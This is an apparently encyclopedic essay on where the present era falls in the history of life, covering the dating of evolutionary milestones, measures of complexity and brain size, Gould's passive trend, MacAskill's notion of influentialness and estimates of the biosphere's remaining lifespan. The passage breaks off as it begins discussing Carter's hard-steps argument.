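# Where the present era sits in the long history of complex life and intelligence

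## What does it mean to place the present in the history of life?

Life has existed on Earth for about four billion years. For most of that time it consisted of microbes, and the subjects of ordinary history books, such as states, writing and machines, appeared only very near the end. Biologists, geologists, economists and philosophers have tried to say where the present falls in this history. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more pressing, because some writers expect intelligence to pass from living bodies into machines, a change they think few earlier events compare with.

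Placing the present in the history of life can mean three things. The first is dating it, which means establishing what happened when and how much time has passed. The second is identifying what kind of event is now under way and whether an event of that kind has happened before. The third is judging how important the present is. Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others, since a period can come late in the history of life and still be unimportant.

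### Four billion years on a marathon course

The dates are easier to grasp as distances. If a hundred million years were one kilometre, the time since the last common ancestor of all living cells would be 42 kilometres, about the length of a marathon, and a century would be one millimetre.

| Event | Years ago | Distance from the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living cells | about 4.2 billion | 42 km |
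| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 3.5–2.5 billion, most likely 3.2–2.8 billion | 35–25 km |
| Lasting oxygen in the air | 2.4–2.2 billion | 24–22 km |
| Last common ancestor of cells with a nucleus | about 1.8 billion, perhaps 2.05 billion | 18–20 km |
| Animals | 800–590 million | 8–6 km |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 3 m |
| Farming | about 12,000 | 12 cm |
| Industry | less than 300 | under 3 mm |
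| Electronic computers | about 80 | under 1 mm |

Hardly any rock survives from the time when life began, so the oldest date comes from a molecular clock. Researchers count the differences between the genes of living species, use dated fossils to estimate how fast such differences build up, and calculate when the species last shared an ancestor. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to date the common ancestor of all living species to 4.2 billion years ago, with a range from 4.33 to 4.09 billion. The study used genes that had already been duplicated before this ancestor lived. Each later split between species therefore appears twice in the gene's family tree, so one fossil can calibrate the clock at two points. The ancestor had some 2,600 proteins, similar to a modern bacterium, and lived among other lineages that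 have since died out. Life itself must therefore be older, but nobody knows by how much.

Rocks give a later and less certain date for the start of life. In *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, Westall (2025) finds tenuous signs of life from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago and abundant signs only from 3.5 billion, and warns that lifeless chemistry can leave very similar marks. Westall also cites a new date for the collision that formed the Moon, about 4.36 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues had assumed that the collision happened 4.51 billion years ago and sterilised the planet. If the new date is right, the older end of their range leaves very little time for life to begin.

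Some bacteria began to split water with the energy of sunlight, releasing oxygen as waste, before the gas built up in the air. Westall dates most of the geological evidence for this process to between 3.2 and 2.8 billion years ago, though some molecular clocks give 3.5 to 3.2 billion and *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* (2025) gives 3.0 to 2.5 billion. Oxygen became a permanent part of the air only with the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and even then it was scarce. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes the event as the point at which oxygen passed a hundred-thousandth of its present level. It dates the arrival of air like today's to only 420 to 400 million years ago, after about nine-tenths of Earth's history had passed.

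Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, appeared in the second half of life's history, or at the earliest around its midpoint. *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* (2024) describes how they differ from bacteria and from archaea, the other major group of cells without a nucleus, in how they feed, move and respond to stimuli. Their genes are also structured differently. "Complex life" means organisms made of eukaryotic cells, especially those with many specialised cells. Oaks and beetles are complex in this sense, but bacteria are not. Sandin, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes*, date the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to about 1.775 billion years ago, or 2.05 billion if they include one disputed fossil that is possibly a red alga. Javaux (2025), in *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic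 microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis*, describes fossil cells from Australia that are 1.78 to 1.73 billion years old and already had an internal skeleton and membranes, so cells with these features existed by then whichever date is right.

Researchers disagree about when animals originated. The oldest clear animal body fossils are 574 million years old, so animals must be older than that, but a molecular clock also needs a maximum age, set at a time before animals existed. The only evidence for such a time is a fossil bed that should contain animals but does not. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, based their maximum on the Lantian beds in China, which are about 602 million years old, and estimated that animals originated 599 to 590 million years ago. For the main branches within the animals, they used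 another Chinese deposit, Weng'an. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, compared Weng'an with a Mongolian deposit from a time when animals certainly existed. The two preserve much the same microfossils, and the Mongolian deposit contains no definite animals either. The absence of animal fossils may therefore mean only that animals did not fossilise there. Using older maximum ages, Lole Durbin and colleagues estimate an origin 800 to 700 million years ago. Their comparison applies less directly to the Lantian beds, which preserve fossils differently, so the younger date remains possible, though with weaker support than before.

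All of human history falls within the last few metres of the scale. Most specialists regard the 300,000-year-old fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco as the earliest of our lineage, according to *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco* (2025). Genetic evidence cited in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026) suggests that our lineage split from the Neanderthals' earlier, 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. Counting from that split would move the starting point back a few metres. Farming began about 12,000 years ago. It arose independently in a dozen centres, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025). *Future-Proofing Agriculture* (2024) dates fig growing in the Jordan Valley to about 11,300 years ago and squash growing in Mexico to about 10,000 years ago. Industry fits into the last three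 millimetres, and the electronic computer, which dates from the 1940s, fits into the last millimetre.

Intelligence is not in the table because nobody can say when it began. Mills and colleagues point out that the word has no standard definition. Some people who search for extraterrestrial life have equated intelligence with building radio telescopes, which humans did not do until the twentieth century. More often, the word is used loosely to mean the ability to learn about one's surroundings and use that knowledge to solve problems. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees and is widespread. Crows use tools, and so do octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us was presumably a tiny marine worm. This looser definition also does not require the learner to be alive.

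### Why biologists distrust talk of "higher" life

Listed by date, these events look like a climb with people at the top. For centuries European scholars saw nature as a similar climb, a Great Chain of Being that ran in a single line from base matter up towards God. Ragan's *Trees and networks before and after Darwin* (2009) traces the rise and fall of this idea. Darwin replaced the line with a branching tree of descent, which has no fixed top and no set direction, though he still wrote of "the higher animals" on the last page of the *Origin of Species*. The older picture persists in teaching. *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* (2020) attributes this to the stock examples, such as the growth of the human brain and the descent of whales from much smaller animals, which give students the impression that evolution makes lineages bigger and cleverer.

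The word "higher" is a problem partly for logical reasons. *Values in evolutionary biology* (2022) quotes the usual definition of progress as a "change towards the better", which combines a description with a value judgment. A biologist can count the kinds of cell in a sponge and in a horse, but can't conclude from those counts that the horse is better.

The facts do not support picturing this history as a ladder either. Organisms that live without oxygen were not replaced by superior ones when oxygen built up in the air; Mills and colleagues note that they have lived continuously in seafloor mud. Sandin and colleagues stress that most eukaryotic diversity is still microbial. We also chose the table's entries by working backwards from humans. The table leaves out the first fungi and the first flowers, but it includes oxygen-producing photosynthesis, which arose in a lineage that is not ancestral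 to us, because we need the oxygen. Working backwards from mushrooms would produce a different list. This chronology does not assume that evolution has a goal, and a species does not rank higher because it appeared later.

### What kind of event, and how important?

Biologists use the name "major transitions" for certain rare changes, such as the merger of a bacterium with an archaeon that probably produced the eukaryotic cell. A change doesn't have to be especially important to qualify. Mills and colleagues mention that naked mole-rat colonies meet the current criteria, and these colonies have no bearing on how humans came about. So even if AI proves to be a major transition, we would need a separate argument to establish that it mattered as much as the greatest of them.

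"Important" is ambiguous. Suppose a storm surge destroys a seaside town. The storm has great *magnitude* because it changes the town more than anything else in its history, whether or not anyone could have steered what happened. Nobody could have held back the sea that night. But ten years earlier, the council had narrowly voted against building a wall. Life went on as before, and hardly anyone remembers the meeting. It still had great *influentialness*, because the people there could have saved the town with two or three more votes.

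The second term comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, whose paper *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. "Expected" means weighted by probability. "Directly" excludes investment, because otherwise earlier people could nearly always count as more influential by saving their money for later people to spend. The definition counts opportunities whether or not people take them, so someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential, even if they did not bother to try.

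Influentialness also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no means of knowing it. That person lived at a "pivotal" time but was not influential. Similarly, an asteroid might have ended human history in 1600, but nobody then knew of the danger or could have done anything about it. Influentialness also varies among people alive in the same year, because a poor farmer far from any centre of power lacks opportunities that others have.

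By this measure, every event before humans existed scores zero. The rise of oxygen transformed the planet's surface, but no one could spend resources on making it go well or badly. The two senses in which people call the present important therefore need separate treatment. MacAskill observes that an age of great danger that nobody could reduce would interest historians but be no help to anyone deciding what to do. Holden Karnofsky makes the same distinction in *How to make the best of the most important century?* on Cold Takes, where "most important" means that people now living have a chance to affect huge numbers of later people, as well as that large events will occur. MacAskill also interprets the claim that we live at the "hinge of history", Derek Parfit's phrase, as a claim about influentialness, although *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) finds unresolved ambiguities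 in the definition.

The size of a change also depends on what it is compared with. Kahane makes this point about importance in general in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*. A slip of the tongue may be important in a career but trivial in the history of a country, and Ben Jonson would have been a more important playwright if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's plays and their influence had been the same. Farming was a very large change in human history, but it may not be large compared with the origin of the eukaryotic cell.

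Kahane also holds that a thing's importance depends on the difference it makes to value, and that causal impact on a large scale is neither necessary nor sufficient for importance. Others, including the philosopher David Benatar, think that nothing can be important on a given scale without a large causal effect on that scale. On Kahane's view, life on Earth could matter to the universe as a whole without ever leaving the planet, provided that nothing elsewhere has value. Magnitude, as used above, is closer to the causal notion, so an upheaval of great magnitude could make the world better or worse.

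### Reference classes and observation selection effects

Any estimate of how unusual the present is depends on the *reference class*, the set of cases with which the present is compared. In MacAskill's example, before considering any evidence about your jokes, the chance that you are among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If the reference class were Edinburgh's professional comedians instead, the chance would be far higher for the same person.

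The history of life offers the same choice on a larger scale. A moment picked at random from the past 4.2 billion years has about a one in 14,000 chance of falling within the time of *Homo sapiens*, while a human being picked at random is certain to have lived in that time. If the class includes people not yet born, the present becomes a smaller share of it. MacAskill estimates that a billion people a century, for the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable, would add 10,000 trillion to those who have already lived. None of these classes is simply the correct one, and a probability about our own time means little unless its author says which class it assumes and why.

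Our evidence about the past is also subject to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers exist. For example, all of your ancestors lived long enough to have a child. This isn't evidence that early death or childlessness was rare, because people who died without having children have no descendants to look them up.

The same holds for planets. All observers will find that life began on their own world, or on the world their ancestors came from, and lasted long enough to produce them, whether life is common in the universe or succeeded only once. The timing of their arrival is also biased, since they must appear before their planet becomes uninhabitable, however long evolution would take on average. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used this reasoning to argue that our late arrival is evidence of "hard steps", stages in evolution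 so improbable that they would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Mills and colleagues suggest instead that we arrived late because our ancestors had to wait for the Earth's surface, and above all its oxygen, to become suitable for them.

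## Has life become more complex, and more intelligent, over time?

The present can be a high point in the history of life only if something has increased over time, and the usual candidate is complexity. Most evolutionary biologists from Lamarck onwards assumed it had increased. McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, found that their case rested mainly on the familiar sequence from single cells to people. That sequence shows little about the rest of life, because many lineages have become simpler. Many parasites have lost parts their ancestors had, and vertebrates have lost skull bones.

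To make the idea testable, McShea defined complexity narrowly, as the number of different kinds of parts a thing has, or of different kinds of interaction among them. Usefulness doesn't count, so a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. This definition leaves open whether humans are especially complex, while one based on what humans do well would put them at the top before anyone had measured anything.

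The definition also rules out any overall ranking by complexity. A balloon is larger than a cannonball by volume but smaller by mass. Similarly, a trilobite might have fewer kinds of parts than a person but more interactions among them. Each kind of complexity needs its own measure, and on each measure the average species, the most complex species and the most common kind of organism can change differently over time.

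### Six measures and their flaws

Cells are the only parts that biologists have managed to compare across all animals. McShea reviews a 1993 study by Valentine and colleagues, who counted the cell types of living animals that they took to resemble the founders of their groups. They plotted the highest counts against the dates when the groups arose, and the maximum rises over time. But anatomists have studied vertebrates, especially people, much more closely than worms, so they have distinguished more of their cell types. Counts from living animals would also be too low for any group that has lost cell types since it arose. McShea thought the figures were compatible with several histories, including a burst of new cell types early in the Phanerozoic, roughly the last 540 million years, followed by little change.

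There is better evidence for a rise in *levels of nesting*. A eukaryotic cell contains the descendants of free-living bacteria, an animal contains eukaryotic cells, and some colonies contain animals so closely joined that they work as one body. Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, describe the rise in the maximum number of levels as one of the most certain trends in the history of life. Below the maximum, the pattern is mixed. Early sponges were mainly solitary and most living ones are modular, but the share of coral genera that form colonies has fallen.

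*Genome size* fails as a measure of complexity. Some lungfish and plants have far more DNA than people do, although biologists once expected elaborate bodies to need more. The largest animal genome cited in *Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) has 129 billion base pairs, more than twenty times its figure for a human. McShea sees no paradox here because instructions and products can differ in complexity, as with mayonnaise, a uniform substance with a complicated recipe.

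*Body size* is easier than complexity to measure in fossils. The volume of the largest known organisms has increased by about sixteen orders of magnitude since the earliest fossils, mostly in two jumps. The first followed the appearance of eukaryotic cells, and the second followed the appearance of large multicellular bodies. Both came during or soon after rises in oxygen. Size is only a rough guide to complexity because animals can evolve larger bodies without gaining any new kinds of parts.

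The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed measuring complexity by the *energy flowing through a system per unit of mass*, which can be calculated for stars and cities as well as organisms. *Energy rate density as a complexity metric and evolutionary driver* (2010) gives values of about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 0.09 for plants, 2 for animals, 15 for the human brain and 50 for modern society, counting fuel in society's energy but only people in its mass. The Sun scores low because its output is spread over an enormous mass. The values rise in the order in which these things appeared, but the measure gives odd results outside the chosen examples. A shrew uses many times more energy per gram than an elephant, and a lit candle scores several hundred times higher than a human being. Energy flow may measure how intensely something is running rather than how complex it is.

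Gillings and colleagues compare the information stored in living things and in machines. They put the world's digital storage in 2014 at 5 × 10²¹ bytes. All the cells on Earth contain an estimated 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs of DNA, or about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes at four base pairs per byte. By these figures the DNA total was more than two million billion times larger, although they describe the two in their abstract as of similar magnitude. They calculate that digital storage, growing at 30 to 38 per cent a year, would catch up in about 110 years, but that assumes growth of 38 per cent. At 30 per cent it would take about 135 years.

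The comparison also depends on whether one counts every copy. If each living person's genome counts once, humanity's genomes come to about 10¹⁹ bytes, and the digital total in 2014 was already 500 times larger. But Hilbert and Priscila López, quoted in *Our Cyborg Future*, counted the DNA in every cell of the body and got roughly 10²³ bits for one adult, some forty times as much as all the world's devices held in 2007. These quantities also don't measure meaning. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, points out that the letters of "hello how are you" have the same entropy, a standard measure of capacity to carry information, when scrambled into nonsense.

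### Gould's passive trend

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but denied that this reflected any general push towards complexity. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), he argued that life had to begin near the lowest complexity at which it can exist, because of chemistry and physics. He called this limit the "left wall". If lineages start beside the wall and their complexity changes at random, they can only spread away from it, so the maximum and average complexity both rise in what is called a *passive trend*. In a *driven trend*, increases in complexity outnumber decreases within lineages.

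A small calculation shows how large an effect chance can have. It starts with 10,000 lineages at the lower limit, set at zero. At every step, each lineage moves up or down one unit with equal probability, except that it stays at zero when a move would take it lower. McShea used the same rule for limits in a computer model of evolving groups.

After 100 steps, average complexity has risen from 0 to about 7.5, and the most complex lineage is typically at about 39. Zero is still the most common value, with about 800 lineages, though the values closest to it have almost as many. After 400 steps, the average has roughly doubled to about 15.5, and zero is still the most common value. Tracking only the most complex lineage would show a long rise, even though no lineage ever had a better than even chance of becoming more complex at any step.

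Suppose instead that each move has a 60 per cent chance of being upward. After 100 steps, the average is about 22 and only about 20 lineages remain at zero. After 400 steps, almost certainly none remain there, so the minimum has risen too.

Gould argued that real life resembles the unbiased case. Bacteria were the most common form of life at the beginning and still are. They live in more environments and use a wider range of chemistry than any other group, and one person's gut contains more *E. coli* cells than the number of humans who have ever lived. Gould therefore rejected the textbook sequence of an age of fishes, an age of reptiles and an age of mammals, arguing that it has always been the "age of bacteria". He also thought the long delay before animals appeared was hard to reconcile with a general advantage for complexity, since life was almost entirely single-celled for the first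 five-sixths of its recorded history. Gould (1995) adds in *The Pattern of Life's History* that much evolutionary change runs towards simpler bodies. A parasite that has lost most of its organs may have prospects as good as those of its more elaborate relatives.

One can question the choice of statistic. Bacteria are the most common form of life by number of cells, but Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that plants hold about four-fifths of the carbon in living things and bacteria only about an eighth. And someone who asks whether the present is a high point is usually asking about maximum complexity, which Gould agreed had risen.

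Knoll and Bambach raise a deeper objection in *Directionality in the history of life* (2000). They accept that lineages spread away from a lower limit, but argue that there are also upper limits, and that a few innovations have broken through them. Bacterial cells can take only so many forms; eukaryotic cells made more possible, and multicellular bodies more still. Body size fits this account better than it fits a simple random walk, in which the maximum rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, without sudden jumps. Their argument makes the rise of the maximum less like plain diffusion, but an upper limit can give way without any steady pressure on most lineages to become more complex.

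### How to tell a push from a drift

Gould's argument shows that a passive trend could produce the rise. Finding out whether it did requires data on particular groups, and McShea described two ways to test it.

One test is to track the complexity of a group's simplest members. If they become more complex while the group gains species, something is probably driving the trend. If their complexity stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because a weak tendency toward complexity can still leave some simple forms. For life as a whole, the minimum has stayed near the level of bacteria, which is consistent with Gould's view but does not prove it.

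The other compares ancestors with their descendants, using lineages far enough above the lower limit to become either simpler or more complex. In a passive trend, descendants should be simpler than their ancestors about as often as they are more complex. In a driven trend, increases in complexity should outnumber decreases. A related method examines the spread of complexity within a branch that began well above the limit. If the whole group has a long tail of complex species but the branch spreads evenly in both directions, the tail probably results from the limit rather than from a tendency toward greater complexity.

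McShea applied the tests to backbones. Most fish have similar vertebrae along the whole backbone, while those of mammals vary considerably, so maximum complexity has risen. But the minimum remained roughly stable, and descendants showed no bias towards greater complexity. Boyajian and Lutz found much the same in ammonoids, extinct shelled relatives of the squid whose shells have folded seams called sutures. According to Discover's *Onward and Upward?*, they measured how convoluted the seams were in 615 genera. Later ammonoids had the most convoluted seams, but a descendant was as likely to have a simpler seam than its ancestor as a more complex one.

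Nesting is harder to test because new levels have appeared so rarely. Marcot and McShea therefore studied smaller changes, such as colonies becoming more or less tightly integrated, using published family trees from across the tree of life. Most of their analyses could not rule out equal rates of increase and decrease, and several groups leaned towards decrease. These results don't show that there is no bias, but a strong general bias towards increase should have been visible.

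Crustaceans are the main counterexample. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much each animal's limbs differ from one another. A lobster has claws, walking legs and swimming limbs, whereas an early crustacean might have had a row of similar legs. In ten or eleven of twelve comparisons between an extinct group from the Palaeozoic (which ended about 250 million years ago) and its modern relatives, the modern animals had more complex limbs. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten or more rises out of twelve would happen only about once in fifty tries. Because the rise occurred in parallel on separate branches, it can't be explained simply by one complex group replacing the others. Adamowicz and colleagues also found that newly appearing groups tended to have more kinds of limb than their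 contemporaries, while groups that were dying out had more repetitive ones.

So driven trends do occur, but they don't show that complexity was useful. Identical limbs can only become less alike, and random changes to one limb at a time will usually make them so. The crustacean result also covers only limbs, just as the other results cover only backbones and seams, and McShea warns that nobody has tested whether one part of a body is a fair guide to the whole.

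McShea's verdict in 1996 was "an emphatic agnosticism" about animals as a whole. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, concludes that the rise in complexity is real but most reasonably read as passive. That reading is the better supported one for life as a whole, although particular groups have, at particular times, had a bias towards greater complexity.

### Bigger brains, several times over

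Fossils don't record intelligence directly, but skulls preserve the size and rough shape of brains. Brain size alone is misleading because large animals have large brains, much of which they may need just to run their bodies. In *Evolution of the Brain and Intelligence* (1973), Harry Jerison proposed dividing an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected of a mammal of its weight. This ratio is the *encephalization quotient*. The expected brain mass in grams is 0.12 times the two-thirds power of body mass in grams.

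The expected brain weight for a 65-kilogram person is about 194 grams, so an actual brain of 1,350 grams gives a quotient of 7. A bottlenose dolphin scores about 4, and a cat, which is close to the average, scores about 1. The sperm whale has the heaviest brain of any animal, at around 8 kilograms, but scores only about 0.6.

The quotient has faults too. It rises when a lineage's body shrinks but its brain doesn't, and it predicts non-human primates' success in problem-solving tests less well than brain size alone. It also ignores how densely neurons are packed. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The brains of parrots and crows therefore have much more processing capacity than their size suggests.

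Fossils do not show a steady rise in relative brain size. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2022) used skull scans to follow mammals after the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Mammals' bodies grew faster than their brains at first, so relative brain size fell. It rose only some ten million years later, separately in several groups. *Bigger is not always better* (Safi, Seid and Dechmann, 2005) reports that fast-flying bats evolved smaller relative brains than their ancestors, while bats that manoeuvre through cluttered places evolved larger ones. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy (ours makes up about 2 per cent of the body but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest), so a smaller brain can be an improvement.

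Primate brain size comes closest to a driven trend. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery and colleagues (2010) estimated ancestral brain and body sizes along the primate family tree. Brains grew along most branches and in all the main groups, with a few reversals, while body size showed no general direction. In the human lineage, brain volume roughly tripled in about three million years, from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres.

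Large or unusually capable brains also evolved separately in toothed whales, in crows and parrots, and in octopuses and their relatives. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its nervous system is laid out quite differently from ours. The common ancestors of these animals had modest brains at best, so the separate origins offer reasonable support for the view that evolution tends towards intelligence. Mills and colleagues describe how biologists reason the same way about eyes. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led Ernst Mayr to judge them not at all improbable.

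But a passive trend would also produce several high scorers. In the unbiased random walk, about 27 of the 10,000 lineages score at least 30, four times the average, after 100 steps. We therefore need to count not only the successes but also the lineages that had the same opportunity and declined or stayed the same. Most animal species are insects, worms and other small-brained creatures that have done well for hundreds of millions of years. The separate origins are also not fully independent, because mammals, birds and octopuses all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor.

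Computer models show that selection can drive a rise in complexity. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes experiments in Polyworld, a simulated world where artificial creatures with neural networks evolve. Selection sometimes favoured more complex networks in these experiments, but they do not show how often the conditions for this occur in nature.

Human intelligence, with language and technology that accumulates over generations, has no known parallel. Gould thought it was a lucky accident that depended on thousands of earlier events, such as the asteroid that wiped out the large dinosaurs and the upright posture of a few African apes. He may be right, but we cannot work out the odds from one case. In PBS's interview *Stephen Jay Gould*, he makes a similar point about life in general, since we have only one example of it. A trait may also look unique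 because other lineages that had it have died out. The evidence supports a tendency towards larger brains in some groups, especially primates, but not across animals as a whole.

### The present by each measure

Whether the present is a peak depends on the measure. Even by measures on which it is a peak, "the present" may have to mean a period of millions of years.

| Measure | Highest known values | Is the present a peak? |
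|---|---|---|
| Cell types | Vertebrates, by counts biased in their favour | Perhaps, but the maximum may have levelled off long ago |
| Levels of nesting | Colonies and insect societies | No; this level is more than 100 million years old |
| Genome size | Some plants and lungfish | No clear trend for it to crown |
| Body size | Blue whale, among animals | Yes at sea; on land the largest dinosaurs were far heavier than elephants |
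| Energy flow per unit mass | Modern society, in Chaisson's comparison | Yes, because of fuel burned outside the body |
| Stored information | DNA, if every cell counts | Not yet for digital data, though they are growing fast |
| Relative brain size | Humans | Yes, though brains reached about this size some 300,000 years ago |

The last few centuries or decades stand out only in energy flow and digital storage, and machines account for most of the recent growth in both. In 2014, digital storage was fifteen orders of magnitude smaller than the information stored in the DNA of all cells. If it kept doubling every two and a half years, it would have grown nearly thirtyfold by 2026, closing about one and a half of those orders of magnitude.

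A record maximum is also less remarkable than it sounds, because when a group keeps spreading away from a lower limit, its most complex member is usually at or near the highest level reached so far. An observer 400 million years ago could have looked at the most elaborate animals alive and called that time a high point too. A passive trend also does not mean that the most complex lineages will keep becoming more complex. In such a trend, a lineage far from the limit is as likely to become simpler as more complex at its next step. The same would be true of brains if their growth had been passive.

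## Do we live early or late in the history of life?

Whether we live early or late in the history of life depends on how much time is left as well as how much has passed. Geologists can estimate when the Earth will become too harsh for plants and animals. Measured against that date, life as a whole is well past its midpoint, but animals are not, because they appeared late. On the timescale of the universe, everything on Earth has happened very near the beginning, since the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years.

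### How long the biosphere has left

The Sun limits how long life can last on Earth. As it fuses hydrogen, its core contracts and fusion speeds up, so the Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter in a billion years and 20 per cent brighter in two billion. In about five billion years it will swell into a red giant and probably engulf the Earth, but the surface will become uninhabitable long before that.

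The weathering of rock acts as a thermostat, so the Earth's temperature doesn't simply follow the Sun's brightness. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, rain dissolves some of it, and the acidic water breaks down silicate rocks. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone on the seafloor. The seafloor eventually sinks into the mantle, and volcanoes release the carbon again. Warmth speeds up weathering, so a hotter Earth removes carbon dioxide from its air faster, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet.

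Plants need carbon dioxide. If weathering responds strongly to temperature, the planet stays cool, but carbon dioxide falls until photosynthesis fails. If it responds weakly, plants keep their supply but eventually overheat.

James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield raised the question in 1982 and estimated that the biosphere would last only another 100 million years. They assumed that plants need at least 150 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with more than 400 today. Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, pointed out that some plants need far less. Maize and sugar cane use C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside their leaves, and can survive on about 10 parts per million. With this change, they estimated that plants would have too little carbon dioxide to survive after 0.9 billion years and that the planet would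 overheat after 1.5 billion. Most later estimates stayed near one billion years.

In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), Graham, Halevy and Abbot nearly doubled that figure. Most of the recent data suggest that weathering responds to temperature more weakly than earlier researchers assumed. Graham and colleagues also lowered the minimum carbon dioxide level for C4 plants to 2.9 parts per million and raised the maximum temperature for land plants from 50°C to 65°C. The higher temperature limit is based on a grass that grows in geothermally heated ground. The grass stayed healthy for weeks with its roots at 65°C for ten hours a day, but only when it hosted a particular fungus that was itself infected with a particular virus.

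In the model by Graham and colleagues, plants also help delay their own starvation. Their roots add carbon dioxide to the soil, which speeds up weathering. As plants decline, weathering slows, so atmospheric carbon dioxide falls more slowly and even rises for a time. Land plants then last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years and die of heat. However, the full range of weathering values tested gives about 0.5 to 1.86 billion years, and one recent study of clays supports a strong response of weathering to temperature, so starvation remains possible.

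Two later studies broadly support the longer estimate. In *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) let volcanic output vary at random and added weathering on the ocean floor, which shortens the estimate by about 300 million years if it responds strongly to temperature. They conclude that a future lifespan of more than a billion years is likely. But when volcanoes vary as much as they seem to have done over the past billion years, they say only that the chance of a shorter lifespan is below 50 per cent.

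Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found that simpler models had exaggerated the warming from a brighter Sun. They examined two extremes of weathering without simulating the process itself. If weathering removes enough carbon dioxide to hold the temperature constant, the level falls below the traditional limit for C4 plants 1.35 billion years from now. Cacti and some water plants might last 1.84 billion years, but their threshold is a tentative guess. If carbon dioxide stays constant, most land plants overheat after 1.68 billion years and all of them after 1.87 billion. These are upper limits, and in a different three-dimensional model the oceans start to boil away after only 1.1 billion years.

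Animals may die out sooner than plants because they need oxygen. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, simulated the Earth's chemistry from 600 million years ago to the present about 400,000 times, with different model settings each time. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued them into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, give or take 0.14 billion. It stayed above 10 per cent for almost as long, because the final fall is abrupt.

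Ozaki and Reinhard are certain that the atmosphere will eventually lose its oxygen, but less certain when. Their date depends partly on plants starving, and their model includes the strong response to temperature that Graham and colleagues dispute. If plants don't starve, oxygen might last longer. One billion years is therefore the better-supported estimate of how long animals have left, and 1.9 billion is close to the upper limit.

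All these estimates assume that nobody intervenes. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention sunshades in space and moving the Earth to a wider orbit. Plants could also evolve. C4 photosynthesis is only about 24 to 35 million years old and has arisen at least 62 times.

### The same moment on different clocks

Plants have another 900 million to 1.9 billion years ahead of them. How far we are through the history of life depends on when one starts counting and which forms of life must survive for that history to continue.

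| What is being timed | Billions of years so far | Billions of years left | Share already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, until the last plants die | 4.2 | 0.9–1.9 | 70–80% |
| Life, until the last microbes die | 4.2 | perhaps 2.8 | 60% |
| Eukaryotes, until the last plants die | 1.8 | 0.9–1.9 | half to two-thirds |
| Animals | 0.6 | 1.0–1.9 | a quarter to two-fifths |
| The universe, until the smallest stars go out | 13.8 | several thousand | well under 1% |

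The row for animals uses the younger of the two disputed dates for their origin. If the older date of 800 million years ago is right, between 30 and 44 per cent of their total time has passed. Someone who studies animal evolution could therefore call the present fairly early, and a microbiologist could call it late, without disagreeing about the facts.

The table also doesn't include an estimate of when our species will end. *Homo sapiens* has existed for 300,000 years, about a three-thousandth of the shortest estimate of the time the biosphere has left. That much time would allow a very long human future, but it isn't a reason to expect one.

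### Carter's hard steps

Our late arrival on Earth looks like a coincidence. The Sun will burn hydrogen for about ten billion years in total, and we appeared when the Earth was nearly five billion years old. Brandon Carter saw no reason for evolution to run on the same timescale as the Sun's fusion, so in 1983 he asked how long evolution would typically take to produce intelligent observers if the Sun lasted forever.

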